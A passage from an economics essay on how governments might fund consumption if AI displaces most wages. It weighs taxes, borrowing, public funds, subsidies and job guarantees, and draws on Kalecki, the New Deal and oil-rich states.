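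The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considers the worry overstated. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that the tax base would erode only if the labor share fell dramatically for many years, and that this is unlikely because displaced workers would find other jobs. That is a fair objection to rewriting the tax code now, but it doesn't address what to do if those workers don't find jobs.

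### What the state could still tax

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labor could ever raise. A higher rate brings in more from each dollar of wages, but people also work less. The maximum, as a share of output, is

labor share / (1 + ε × labor share),

where ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labor share is 60%, and less than 5% when the labor share is 5%. By then the state would be taking almost the whole wage.

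The government would have to look elsewhere, and it has more options than taxes:

| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | Works without paid work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital, funding transfers | Owners | Anyone the state chooses | Yes |
| Tax on consumption, funding transfers | Everyone who buys | Anyone the state chooses | Yes |
| Borrowing | Lenders now, taxpayers later | Anyone the state chooses | Yes, while lenders are willing |
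| Creating money | Nobody while machines stand idle, everyone once prices rise | Anyone the state chooses | Yes, up to capacity |
| Public investment fund | Whoever supplies the shares | Usually every resident | Yes |
| Employment subsidy or labor-tax cut | Other taxpayers | People with jobs | No |
| Public jobs | Taxpayers or lenders | People who take the jobs | Only as a transfer with a work requirement |

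Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing consumption once most labor income has gone. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 5% by waiting a year to spend it. With a 50% sales tax, the money buys $66.67 worth of goods today or $70 worth next year, so waiting still brings 5% more. A 50% tax on capital income would cut the return to 2.5%, giving them less reason to save and invest. A consumption tax at a constant rate works like a one-time levy on existing wealth that people pay as they spend it. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a rate of about 37.5% would raise as much as all current US taxes.

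In the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*, the economist Arun Advani also says governments "could do a lot with a consumption tax" if AI made many things cheaper. A cash payment to everyone can more than offset the burden on the poor, which is the usual complaint about such taxes.

A consumption tax is much less suited to a shortage of demand, because it collects little from people who don't spend. Suppose owners earn $95 of an economy's $100 and buy $40 worth of goods, while workers earn $5. For workers to buy the other $60 worth, the tax would have to be 137.5%. Owners would pay $95 for their goods, including $55 in tax. The state would give workers $137.50 but collect $82.50 of it back in tax on their purchases. Korinek and Lockwood's argument works best if owners save in order to consume later. In Fornaro and Wolf's model and in Caballero's, owners also value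 wealth for its own sake, so they might never spend much of their income.

A tax on capital income can move money from owners to workers at once. In Imas's example, each dollar moved adds 70 cents of consumption before any multiplier. To fund the whole 52%, the state would have to take about 55% of owners' income, compared with a federal corporate tax rate of 21%. The main weakness is that owners might build fewer machines, which would matter most in an economy already short of them.

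Korinek and Lockwood would therefore separate the normal return on capital, which is the minimum needed to persuade someone to invest, from rents, which are anything above it. If investors would build a data center for a 5% return and it earns 20% because it has no competitors, the state could take the extra 15 percentage points in tax and they would still build it. Land, radio spectrum and unique datasets also earn rents. But a 20% return may be fair compensation for the risk of earning nothing, and a tax office can't easily distinguish that from a rent.

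One way around this is to let firms deduct the full amount of an investment immediately. If the tax rate is 55% and a company spends $100 million on a data center, its tax bill falls by $55 million. The state has in effect paid for 55% of the data center, and it later takes 55% of the data center's earnings. The company earns the same rate of return on its own $45 million as it would without the tax. This works only if the state also pays companies that make losses, which Korinek and Lockwood consider hard to arrange.

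They also consider an economy in which AI systems produce most things and use a growing share of them for purposes that never reach human consumers. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, so the state would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4% a year. If capital were worth three times yearly output, a 4% tax would raise 12% of output, still far short of 52%.

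### Borrowing the money or creating it

A smaller transfer is enough if the state borrows the money instead of taxing owners, because owners then keep their income and go on spending 20 cents of each dollar. In Imas's example, the state would have to pay out about $41 a year instead of $52. Owners could buy the bonds with the income they don't spend.

After ten years, though, the debt would be about four times yearly output, even before interest. At an interest rate of 2%, the state would owe bondholders interest equal to 8% of output every year, and most of it would go to people who save it. Borrowing therefore works better for a few bad years than for a permanent loss of wages.

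If the central bank created the money instead, the state would not have to find buyers for its bonds. Creating money need not raise prices while machines stand idle, but the money people don't spend would accumulate. After ten years, owners and others would hold about $400 of it in an economy that produces $100 a year. If they spent a tenth of that at once, demand would jump by $40, and the central bank would have to choose between inflation and much higher interest rates. Price and Suresh support using monetary or fiscal tools against AI-driven deflation, but advise caution about adding to the debt.

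### A public share of the machines

The state could also own part of the capital through a fund and pay out the returns. Imas prefers this to a tax on AI companies because he expects it to support demand without discouraging investment. He gives the Alaska Permanent Fund as an example.

Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into this fund since the 1970s and pays nearly every resident the same dividend. The dividend was $1,702 in 2024, including an energy payment of about $300, and $1,000 in 2025. The $50,000 a person in the American version of Imas's example is about 50 times the 2025 dividend. The economist Lorenz Kueng found that Alaskan households spent about a quarter of the dividend on services and nondurable goods within three months, and that richer households spent a larger share than poorer ones. This counts against models in which the rich spend little, but the dividend, like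 the French debit cards, is too small to provide conclusive evidence.

The fund would have to own about 55% of all capital to pay out 52% of national income when owners receive 95%. The state could buy shares at market prices, but it would need the money, and prices might already reflect the profits it hoped to share. It could also require companies to hand over shares, but that would effectively be a tax, and investors who expected further demands would be as reluctant to build as under a profits tax. Imas's claim about investment therefore holds only if the fund acquires its shares without discouraging investors.

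Korinek and Lockwood see public investment funds mainly as insurance to take out early. The public will already have a share of the gains if AI displaces many people, and the state will still own ordinary investments if it doesn't. They also count voluntary promises by companies to share exceptional profits as this kind of insurance.

A fund does not guarantee the payments. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend because oil revenue had collapsed, and the payment dropped from $2,072 to $1,022.

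### Making people cheaper to employ

Fornaro and Wolf focus on employment subsidies, which pay part of each worker's wage. In their model, owners fund the subsidy through a lump-sum tax, which doesn't depend on what they do. A cut in labor taxes has the same effect.

When automation reduces the labor share from 60% to 57% in the simple version of the model, output drops from $100 to $93. To prevent this, the state could pay about 5% of every wage. Firms would still spend $57 on labor, but workers would receive $57/0.95 = $60, as before. Owners would pay the $3 difference in tax and keep the $40 they were already spending.

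The subsidy also helps with inflation. If the state paid about 2% of each wage in the first year of automation, labor would cost firms less without cutting workers' pay. In the model, that would cancel the 2.2% rise in prices that full employment otherwise causes. The subsidy is the only instrument considered here that both raises spending and lowers firms' costs.

The subsidy's effect on investment depends on the state of the economy. In a slump, more spending makes it worthwhile to build machines. At full employment, workers' extra consumption leads the central bank to raise interest rates, so firms invest less. Fornaro and Wolf therefore want governments to calibrate it carefully.

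The tax that funds it is a bigger problem. No government has a large tax on owners that leaves their behavior unchanged, and cutting labor taxes would reduce federal revenue, most of which comes from them.

The subsidy would also become absurdly large as work disappears. If private firms paid only 5% of national income in wages and workers needed 57%, the state would have to pay 91% of every wage. Fornaro and Wolf assume a subsidy too small to change which tasks firms automate. But with their numbers, a subsidy of about a quarter of the wage would make people cheaper than machines for the automated tasks. Firms would then hire people to do work that machines could do at a lower real cost, and the economy would lose some of the gains from automation.

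### Hiring people directly

A public jobs program can pay wages without a private employer. Economists at the Levy Economics Institute of Bard College, including Pavlina Tcherneva and L. Randall Wray, have long argued for a job guarantee, under which anyone who wants work could have a public job at a fixed wage. The federal government would pay, and local organizations would run the projects. Spending would rise when private firms lay people off and fall when they hire, so Congress would not have to judge the size of each slump. In a 2018 plan, the Levy economists proposed $15 an hour plus benefits. They expected up to about 15 million people to take part, at a net cost of roughly 1–1.5% of GDP.

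This would be far more than the WPA achieved, and it could work well in a deep recession, but it would not come close to replacing most wages. Giving almost every worker, or 160 million people, a full-time public job at $15 an hour would cost about $5 trillion a year. That is 16% of GDP, well short of the 52% in Imas's example.

A writer in The Sling, an economics and competition policy site, argues for a federal jobs program over retraining, because nobody knows which skills will stay useful and retraining did little for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that usually favors lower taxes, wants to raise the limit on what employers can deduct for training workers. Training makes sense if AI moves jobs from one occupation to another, but it can't replace lost wages if there are no jobs to train for.

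If machines could do nearly everything, public jobs would be a transfer that people had to give up 40 hours a week to collect. Korinek and Lockwood cite an earlier result by Korinek and Juelfs that a work requirement improves welfare only if work brings benefits that people ignore when deciding whether to work, such as political stability, contact with others or a structure for the day. Otherwise, the state should pay people whether they work or not. These benefits may be large, but they are a reason to offer clubs, classes and volunteer work as well as jobs, and they have little to do with consumer demand.

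### What companies, politicians and researchers propose

Most proposals in 2026 combine several of these instruments, and few give amounts. In its policy paper, OpenAI calls for taxes on automated labor and on the returns to capital from AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. The company warns that falling payroll taxes would endanger Social Security, Medicaid and food assistance. It also suggests a public wealth fund and trials of a 32-hour week. If weekly pay stays the same, a 32-hour week raises hourly pay by 25%, which moves income to workers but also gives firms another reason to automate.

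In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI companies might pay the government 3% of the revenue from their models. On $500 billion of revenue, that would raise $15 billion, or about 0.05% of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood would charge such taxes only on AI services sold to final consumers. If a hospital pays tax on the AI it uses, it has a reason to stick with a more expensive method, and patients pay more. Korinek and Lockwood leave aside taxes meant to change what firms do, such as Falk and Tsoukalas's tax on automation.

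Congress has options besides Casar's tax on AI to fund public jobs. ITEP, a research group that favors more progressive taxes, says lawmakers could use their taxing power to spread the gains more evenly, charge for specific harms, or acquire a public stake in AI companies.

RAND's recommendations cover the widest range of outcomes. Price and Suresh would shift taxes from wages towards companies and particular goods, and would plan a universal income or transfer program in case displaced workers don't find jobs. They would consider special taxes, regulation or even nationalization if a few firms made enormous profits. Planning for different scenarios is sensible when nobody knows who will earn the money. For example, a government that relied on taxing monopoly profits would have little to spend if competition drove the price of AI down to cost.

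### When the profits are in another country

A tax on AI profits also depends on companies reporting those profits where the government can tax them. A company can assign the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary to use them, which shifts profit there. Price and Suresh want to end this practice. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but American companies have since won an exemption from its main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

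Governments can more easily tax things that can't move. Buyers pay sales taxes where they live, even if the seller keeps its profits in Bermuda. Land can't leave the country, and an AI company can't easily move a finished data center, though it can build the next one elsewhere. The United States has more room to tax capital than most countries, because few companies would give up American customers, power supplies and staff to avoid a moderate tax.

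Britain depends less on taxing work than the United States does. Taxes on labor made up 42% of UK government revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. But if a London law firm replaces its junior lawyers with an American AI system, Britain loses the income tax they paid, while much of the profit goes to California.

Poorer countries could be much worse off. The Philippines has around 1.8 million people working in call centers and other office services, mostly for foreign clients, and the industry brings in roughly 8% of the country's GDP. If an American bank replaced its call center in Manila with AI, the Philippine government would lose the taxes on those wages and couldn't tax the money the bank saved. A sales tax wouldn't help, because the bank's customers are not in the Philippines.

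The lost jobs had also earned the Philippines dollars, which paid for imported fuel and food. Its central bank can create pesos and give them to the people who lost their jobs, but if the country earns fewer dollars, the new money would mostly weaken the peso and make imports more expensive. It would restore demand for haircuts and local vegetables, but not the country's ability to buy oil. Borrowing dollars would help for a while, but the country would have to earn dollars to repay them.

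A country can share in foreign AI profits by owning foreign shares. Norway's oil fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, so Norwegians already own a small part of the American AI industry. Most countries that depend on exporting office work have no such fund and would have to save for decades to build one. Without one, they would need new exports or money from the countries where the profits end up, but national tax and transfer systems normally pay only a country's own residents.

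## Whether owners would support state-funded consumption

Replacing most wages with state payments would mean taking a lot of money from owners, who are well placed to prevent it. A hopeful view is that owners would agree to fund consumers' spending because they need customers.

No single owner would volunteer to fund consumption. Suppose a supermarket chain makes 1% of all sales to households, and its owner gives $100 to people without wages. If they spend $90 of it, the chain receives about 90 cents, most of which goes on restocking the shelves, and other firms receive the rest of the $90. This is the same demand externality that arises when a firm lays off workers. A tax solves the problem because every owner pays at once, so an owner who would never make the gift might still support the tax.

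### What owners would get back

Whether owners as a group would gain depends on what else they could do with the money. In the earlier example based on Kalecki's profit identity, the economy can produce $100 of goods, the labor share is 5%, and workers spend everything they receive. Output is only about $42 because owners spend only $40. Three changes could raise it to $100:

| | No change | Tax of $55 on owners, paid to workers | State borrows $55 from owners for workers | Owners spend $55 more |
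|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $42 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Owners' income after tax | $40 | $40 | $95 | $95 |
| Goods owners buy | $40 | $40 | $40 | $95 |
| Goods workers buy | $2 | $60 | $60 | $5 |

The tax takes 58% of profits, but owners still have their original $40 because workers spend the money and it returns as profit. Workers get $58 more in goods, which otherwise idle machines produce. Owners therefore have no financial reason to oppose the tax or campaign for it. If workers saved a tenth of the transfer, owners would be $5.50 worse off.

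The last column shows the main problem with the hopeful answer. Owners who find another $55 worth of things to buy or build can keep their firms busy without selling to workers, and they keep the goods. If they were already doing so, the tax would take $55 worth of goods a year from them, because no idle machines would be left to supply the workers.

The tax also divides owners. It cuts the profit of firms that sell to owners from $38 to $16 and raises the profit of firms that sell to workers from $2 to $24. The owner of a discount store would welcome this shift, the owner of a company that builds private jets would not, and an investor with shares in every company would hardly notice it.

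Firms with heavy fixed costs have more to gain than most. A carmaker with sales of $100 might pay $60 for its factories however many cars it makes, and another $30 for steel, power and staff, leaving a profit of $10. If sales drop by 10%, its costs fall by only $3, and its profit drops to $3. It would be better off paying a $4 tax that restored its sales, which would leave a profit of $6.

Owners do best when the state borrows. They earn $95 instead of $40 and receive government bonds in return for goods that their machines would not otherwise have made.

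### Why business leaders might refuse a boom

In the 1930s, however, big business fought this kind of borrowing. In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), Kalecki asked why business leaders would turn down a "synthetic" boom that raised their profits. The essay is among the most-cited articles in the history of The Political Quarterly, according to the journal's *Rediscovering Kalecki*.

Kalecki didn't think the debt could explain their refusal. The state could pay the interest with an annual tax on capital, which owners would pay and then get back as bondholders. Some would lose and others would gain, but their total income would stay the same. He therefore looked for political motives.

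One reason Kalecki gave for owners to oppose state spending was that it would weaken their influence over the government. As long as jobs depend on private investment, politicians have to avoid anything that might unsettle investors. A government that can create jobs with its own spending can ignore investors. Kalecki thought the doctrine of balanced budgets served to protect owners' influence.

Business leaders also disliked what the state would spend the money on. Schools and roads do not compete with private firms, but a government that ran out of such projects might nationalize the railways or the power companies. Kalecki observed that business experts opposed payments to consumers much more violently than public investment, although such payments carry no risk of nationalization. He attributed this to a moral rule that people must earn their bread by work, "unless you happen to have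 private means".

The third motive was to maintain discipline at work. If full employment lasted, workers would no longer fear dismissal because they could easily find other jobs. They would strike more often, and bosses would lose authority. Kalecki expected higher wages mainly to raise prices rather than reduce profits, but he thought business leaders cared more about discipline than about profits.

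Kalecki predicted that business owners would accept public works in a slump and demand cuts once jobs returned. Until then, they would ask for lower interest rates and business taxes. He objected that both would have to fall further in every slump, until the interest rate was negative and the income tax had become a subsidy.

The essay contains little direct evidence about motives. Its main example of the cycle is the recession of 1937–38, which Kalecki attributes to the drastic cut in the deficit, although tighter money probably contributed. Bankers who opposed deficits might have sincerely feared inflation, and Kalecki concedes that some of the experts believed their own arguments.

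The pandemic fits his theory better, because business accepted generous transfers while it had no use for the recipients' labor and opposed them once it wanted those workers back. In March 2020 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, urged Congress to pass the law that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and the Senate approved it 96 to 0. In May 2021, when employers were struggling to hire, the Chamber called for an end to the $300 supplement then in force.

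If machines did nearly all the work, this objection would disappear, since employers would not care whether a monthly payment made people turn down jobs. But it would remain during a long transition in which firms still needed, say, half of today's workers. The moral rule might outlast the objection. Roosevelt called relief a narcotic even though millions of people could not find work, so the rule does not depend only on what employers need.

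Investors would also keep their influence over governments, because AI companies could still threaten to build elsewhere. Kalecki was trying to explain why owners opposed spending that cost them nothing. They would also have a simpler reason to oppose a permanent transfer funded by taxes, because it would leave them with fewer real goods whenever machines were not idle.

### Businessmen for and against the New Deal

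A few prominent businessmen of the 1930s accepted that they had to fund their customers' spending. Marriner Eccles, a Utah banker, began his 1933 testimony to the Senate Finance Committee by listing his companies. Besides the banks, he had interests in sugar, butter and ice cream, retail lumber yards, and a construction firm that was helping to build Boulder Dam. These businesses needed ordinary customers, solvent borrowers or public contracts. Eccles told the senators that if people could buy again, profits would rise until the federal budget balanced by itself, and he warned that the country otherwise risked revolution.

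Kelton's *Reading Between the Lines* (2013) discusses a later memo in which Eccles was willing to use taxes as well as borrowing. He thought the government might raise taxes when national income was high and rising, to keep money flowing to poor and elderly people, whose purchases helped to "preserve existing capital". Nelson's *Jumping the Abyss* quotes him telling fellow capitalists in 1935 that they had to decide "how much we are going to pay for capitalism". That December he complained to Roosevelt that the people who had run the country in the 1920s wanted "power rather than recovery".

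Edward Filene, a Boston clothing store owner, was one of the largest donors to the Pollak Foundation, which sent books on purchasing power to members of Congress, according to *Reviving Growth Keynesianism*. By March 1935 he was appealing mainly to fear. The Harvard Crimson's *Filene Speaks* reports his warning that business had to support Roosevelt's program or face the followers of Townsend, of the radio priest Charles Coughlin and of Senator Huey Long, who wanted to cap private fortunes. The three men supposedly had 34 million supporters in total. Filene blamed business for having "stalled and balked and held back". He withdrew from the Chamber of Commerce in 1936, according to Time's *Milestones, Oct. 4, 1937*. EBSCO's *Edward Albert Filene* describes him as increasingly disillusioned by what he saw as businessmen's self-destructive behavior.

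The American Liberty League, founded in 1934, campaigned against the New Deal, which it called an attack on property and the Constitution. Much of its money came from the du Pont family, whose chemical company owned nearly a quarter of General Motors. General Motors earned almost nothing in 1932 but about $238 million in 1936, when veterans were spending their bonus on cars. The du Ponts spent heavily to defeat Roosevelt that year, though few owners in the country had gained more from the return of customers.

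The du Ponts also stood to lose from higher taxes and stronger unions. A 1935 law raised the top income tax rate from 63% to 79%, and another protected unions. Strikers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936–37, and the company had to recognize their union. The family's hostility fits Kalecki's point about discipline, though the taxes alone might explain it. Either way, the du Ponts' conduct is stronger evidence that owners would oppose state-funded consumption than Eccles's and Filene's speeches are that they would support it.

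Scholars disagree about how much business support mattered to the New Deal. Thomas Ferguson argues that unions and social insurance cost little for oil companies, large banks and other businesses with small payrolls, and that these businesses became an important part of Roosevelt's coalition. Peter Swenson finds that some employers who already paid well wanted the law to impose similar costs on lower-paying rivals. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson reply that much of this support came only once business leaders saw that some kind of law would pass. Michael Goldfield emphasizes pressure from workers, about 1.5 million of whom went on strike in 1934.

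Votes and strikes explain the outcome better than Ferguson's argument does. The National Association of Manufacturers opposed both Social Security and the union law, and Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states in 1936 with most of organized business against him. Ferguson's argument is still relevant to automation, because owners with hardly any workers would have less to fear from policies that strengthen labor.

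### When nobody needs people's work

Automation would also make strikes useless. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI systems earned the money instead, the government would get little back from a school.

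Drago and Laine compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or another resource instead of taxing their citizens' work. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would treat a rise in corporate taxes towards those levels as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

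Drago and Laine also reject the idea that owners need mass consumption. In their view, firms would depend on ordinary customers only for a short time, and then most businesses serving those customers would shrink. Landlords, power companies and AI firms would trade with one another and serve the goals of states and rich people, such as settling Mars. This resembles the economy Tugan-Baranovsky imagined, in which machines mostly make more machines. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals.

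*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar outcome that nobody has to plan. States need their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. AI could gradually reduce each of these needs. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if the state replaced lost wages with transfers, people would depend on the state while it depended less on them, and it could use the payments as leverage. Transfers could therefore sustain consumer spending and still leave recipients with little power.

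In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks elites would have no incentive to support a basic income if they no longer needed everyone else, but he presents this as an extreme and unlikely scenario. He attributes the welfare states of industrial countries to fear of socialist revolution.

These arguments show that governments could lose some reasons to support people, but governments might continue anyway, because that support might also become very cheap. Retired Americans do little paid work and no military service, yet the federal government spends roughly 8% of GDP on Social Security and Medicare. Retirees vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits. The comparison is imperfect, because most retirees paid into these programs for decades and today's workers expect to benefit later.

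People can vote without a job, so a majority that had lost its wages could elect a government that promised transfers. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. But a forum post titled *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* warns that courts, parties and civic groups became strong while rulers needed ordinary people's cooperation, and may not work the same way without it. Owners could also try to change what voters want. In the *Polarization by Design* (2025) model, a single elite that needs majority approval divides the public faster when AI makes persuasion cheaper. With two rival elites, cheaper persuasion could speed up or slow down the division.

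### What oil-rich states did for their people

Some governments already have little need for their citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026) urges states to tax AI before they lose interest in their citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is badly wrong about Oman.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both later earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

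Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced a rebellion that aimed to overthrow them, and they used welfare to win over the population. In a worldwide comparison, oil-rich states that faced such a movement had secondary school enrollment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than those that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil. Poor rulers often have to choose between soldiers and schools, but oil-rich rulers can pay for both, as could a state with large revenues from AI.

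This is good evidence that fear of unrest can make elites generous even when they don't need people's work. Drago and Laine doubt that the generosity would last, because AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless, and rulers could then take the benefits back. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programs to persist, because cutting them helps opponents rally support.

Saudi Arabia's king announced more than $100 billion of new spending in early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world. Yet Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) reports that several Gulf monarchies cut energy subsidies in the following years, although many scholars had thought their citizens would not accept the cuts. Small payments might not prevent conflict, since Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that sharing a small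 part of oil wealth can trigger it, while sharing a large part can prevent it.

Most statistical studies link resource income to worse health and education, but many of them unfairly compare resource-rich countries with others at the same income. Suppose oil raises a country's income from $5,000 to $20,000 a person. Its schools will probably look disappointing next to those of other countries at $20,000, even if they are much better than they would have been without oil. Eibl and Hertog note that a few studies avoid this mistake and find that resources improve health and education.

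Democracies seem to do better. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after they found oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known success, with a fund worth more than $300,000 a person. But most Norwegians work and pay taxes, so Norway shows that voters can get a share of a windfall while the state still needs them, but not what would happen if it no longer did.

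Kuwait and Qatar are closer to that situation, though neither is a democracy. Foreigners do most of the work there, but the state provides much less for them than for citizens, who receive free health care and well-paid government jobs that often require little of them. Benefits in these countries depend more on citizenship than on how much the state needs a person's labor. If AI-rich states behaved the same way, their own citizens could live well without working.
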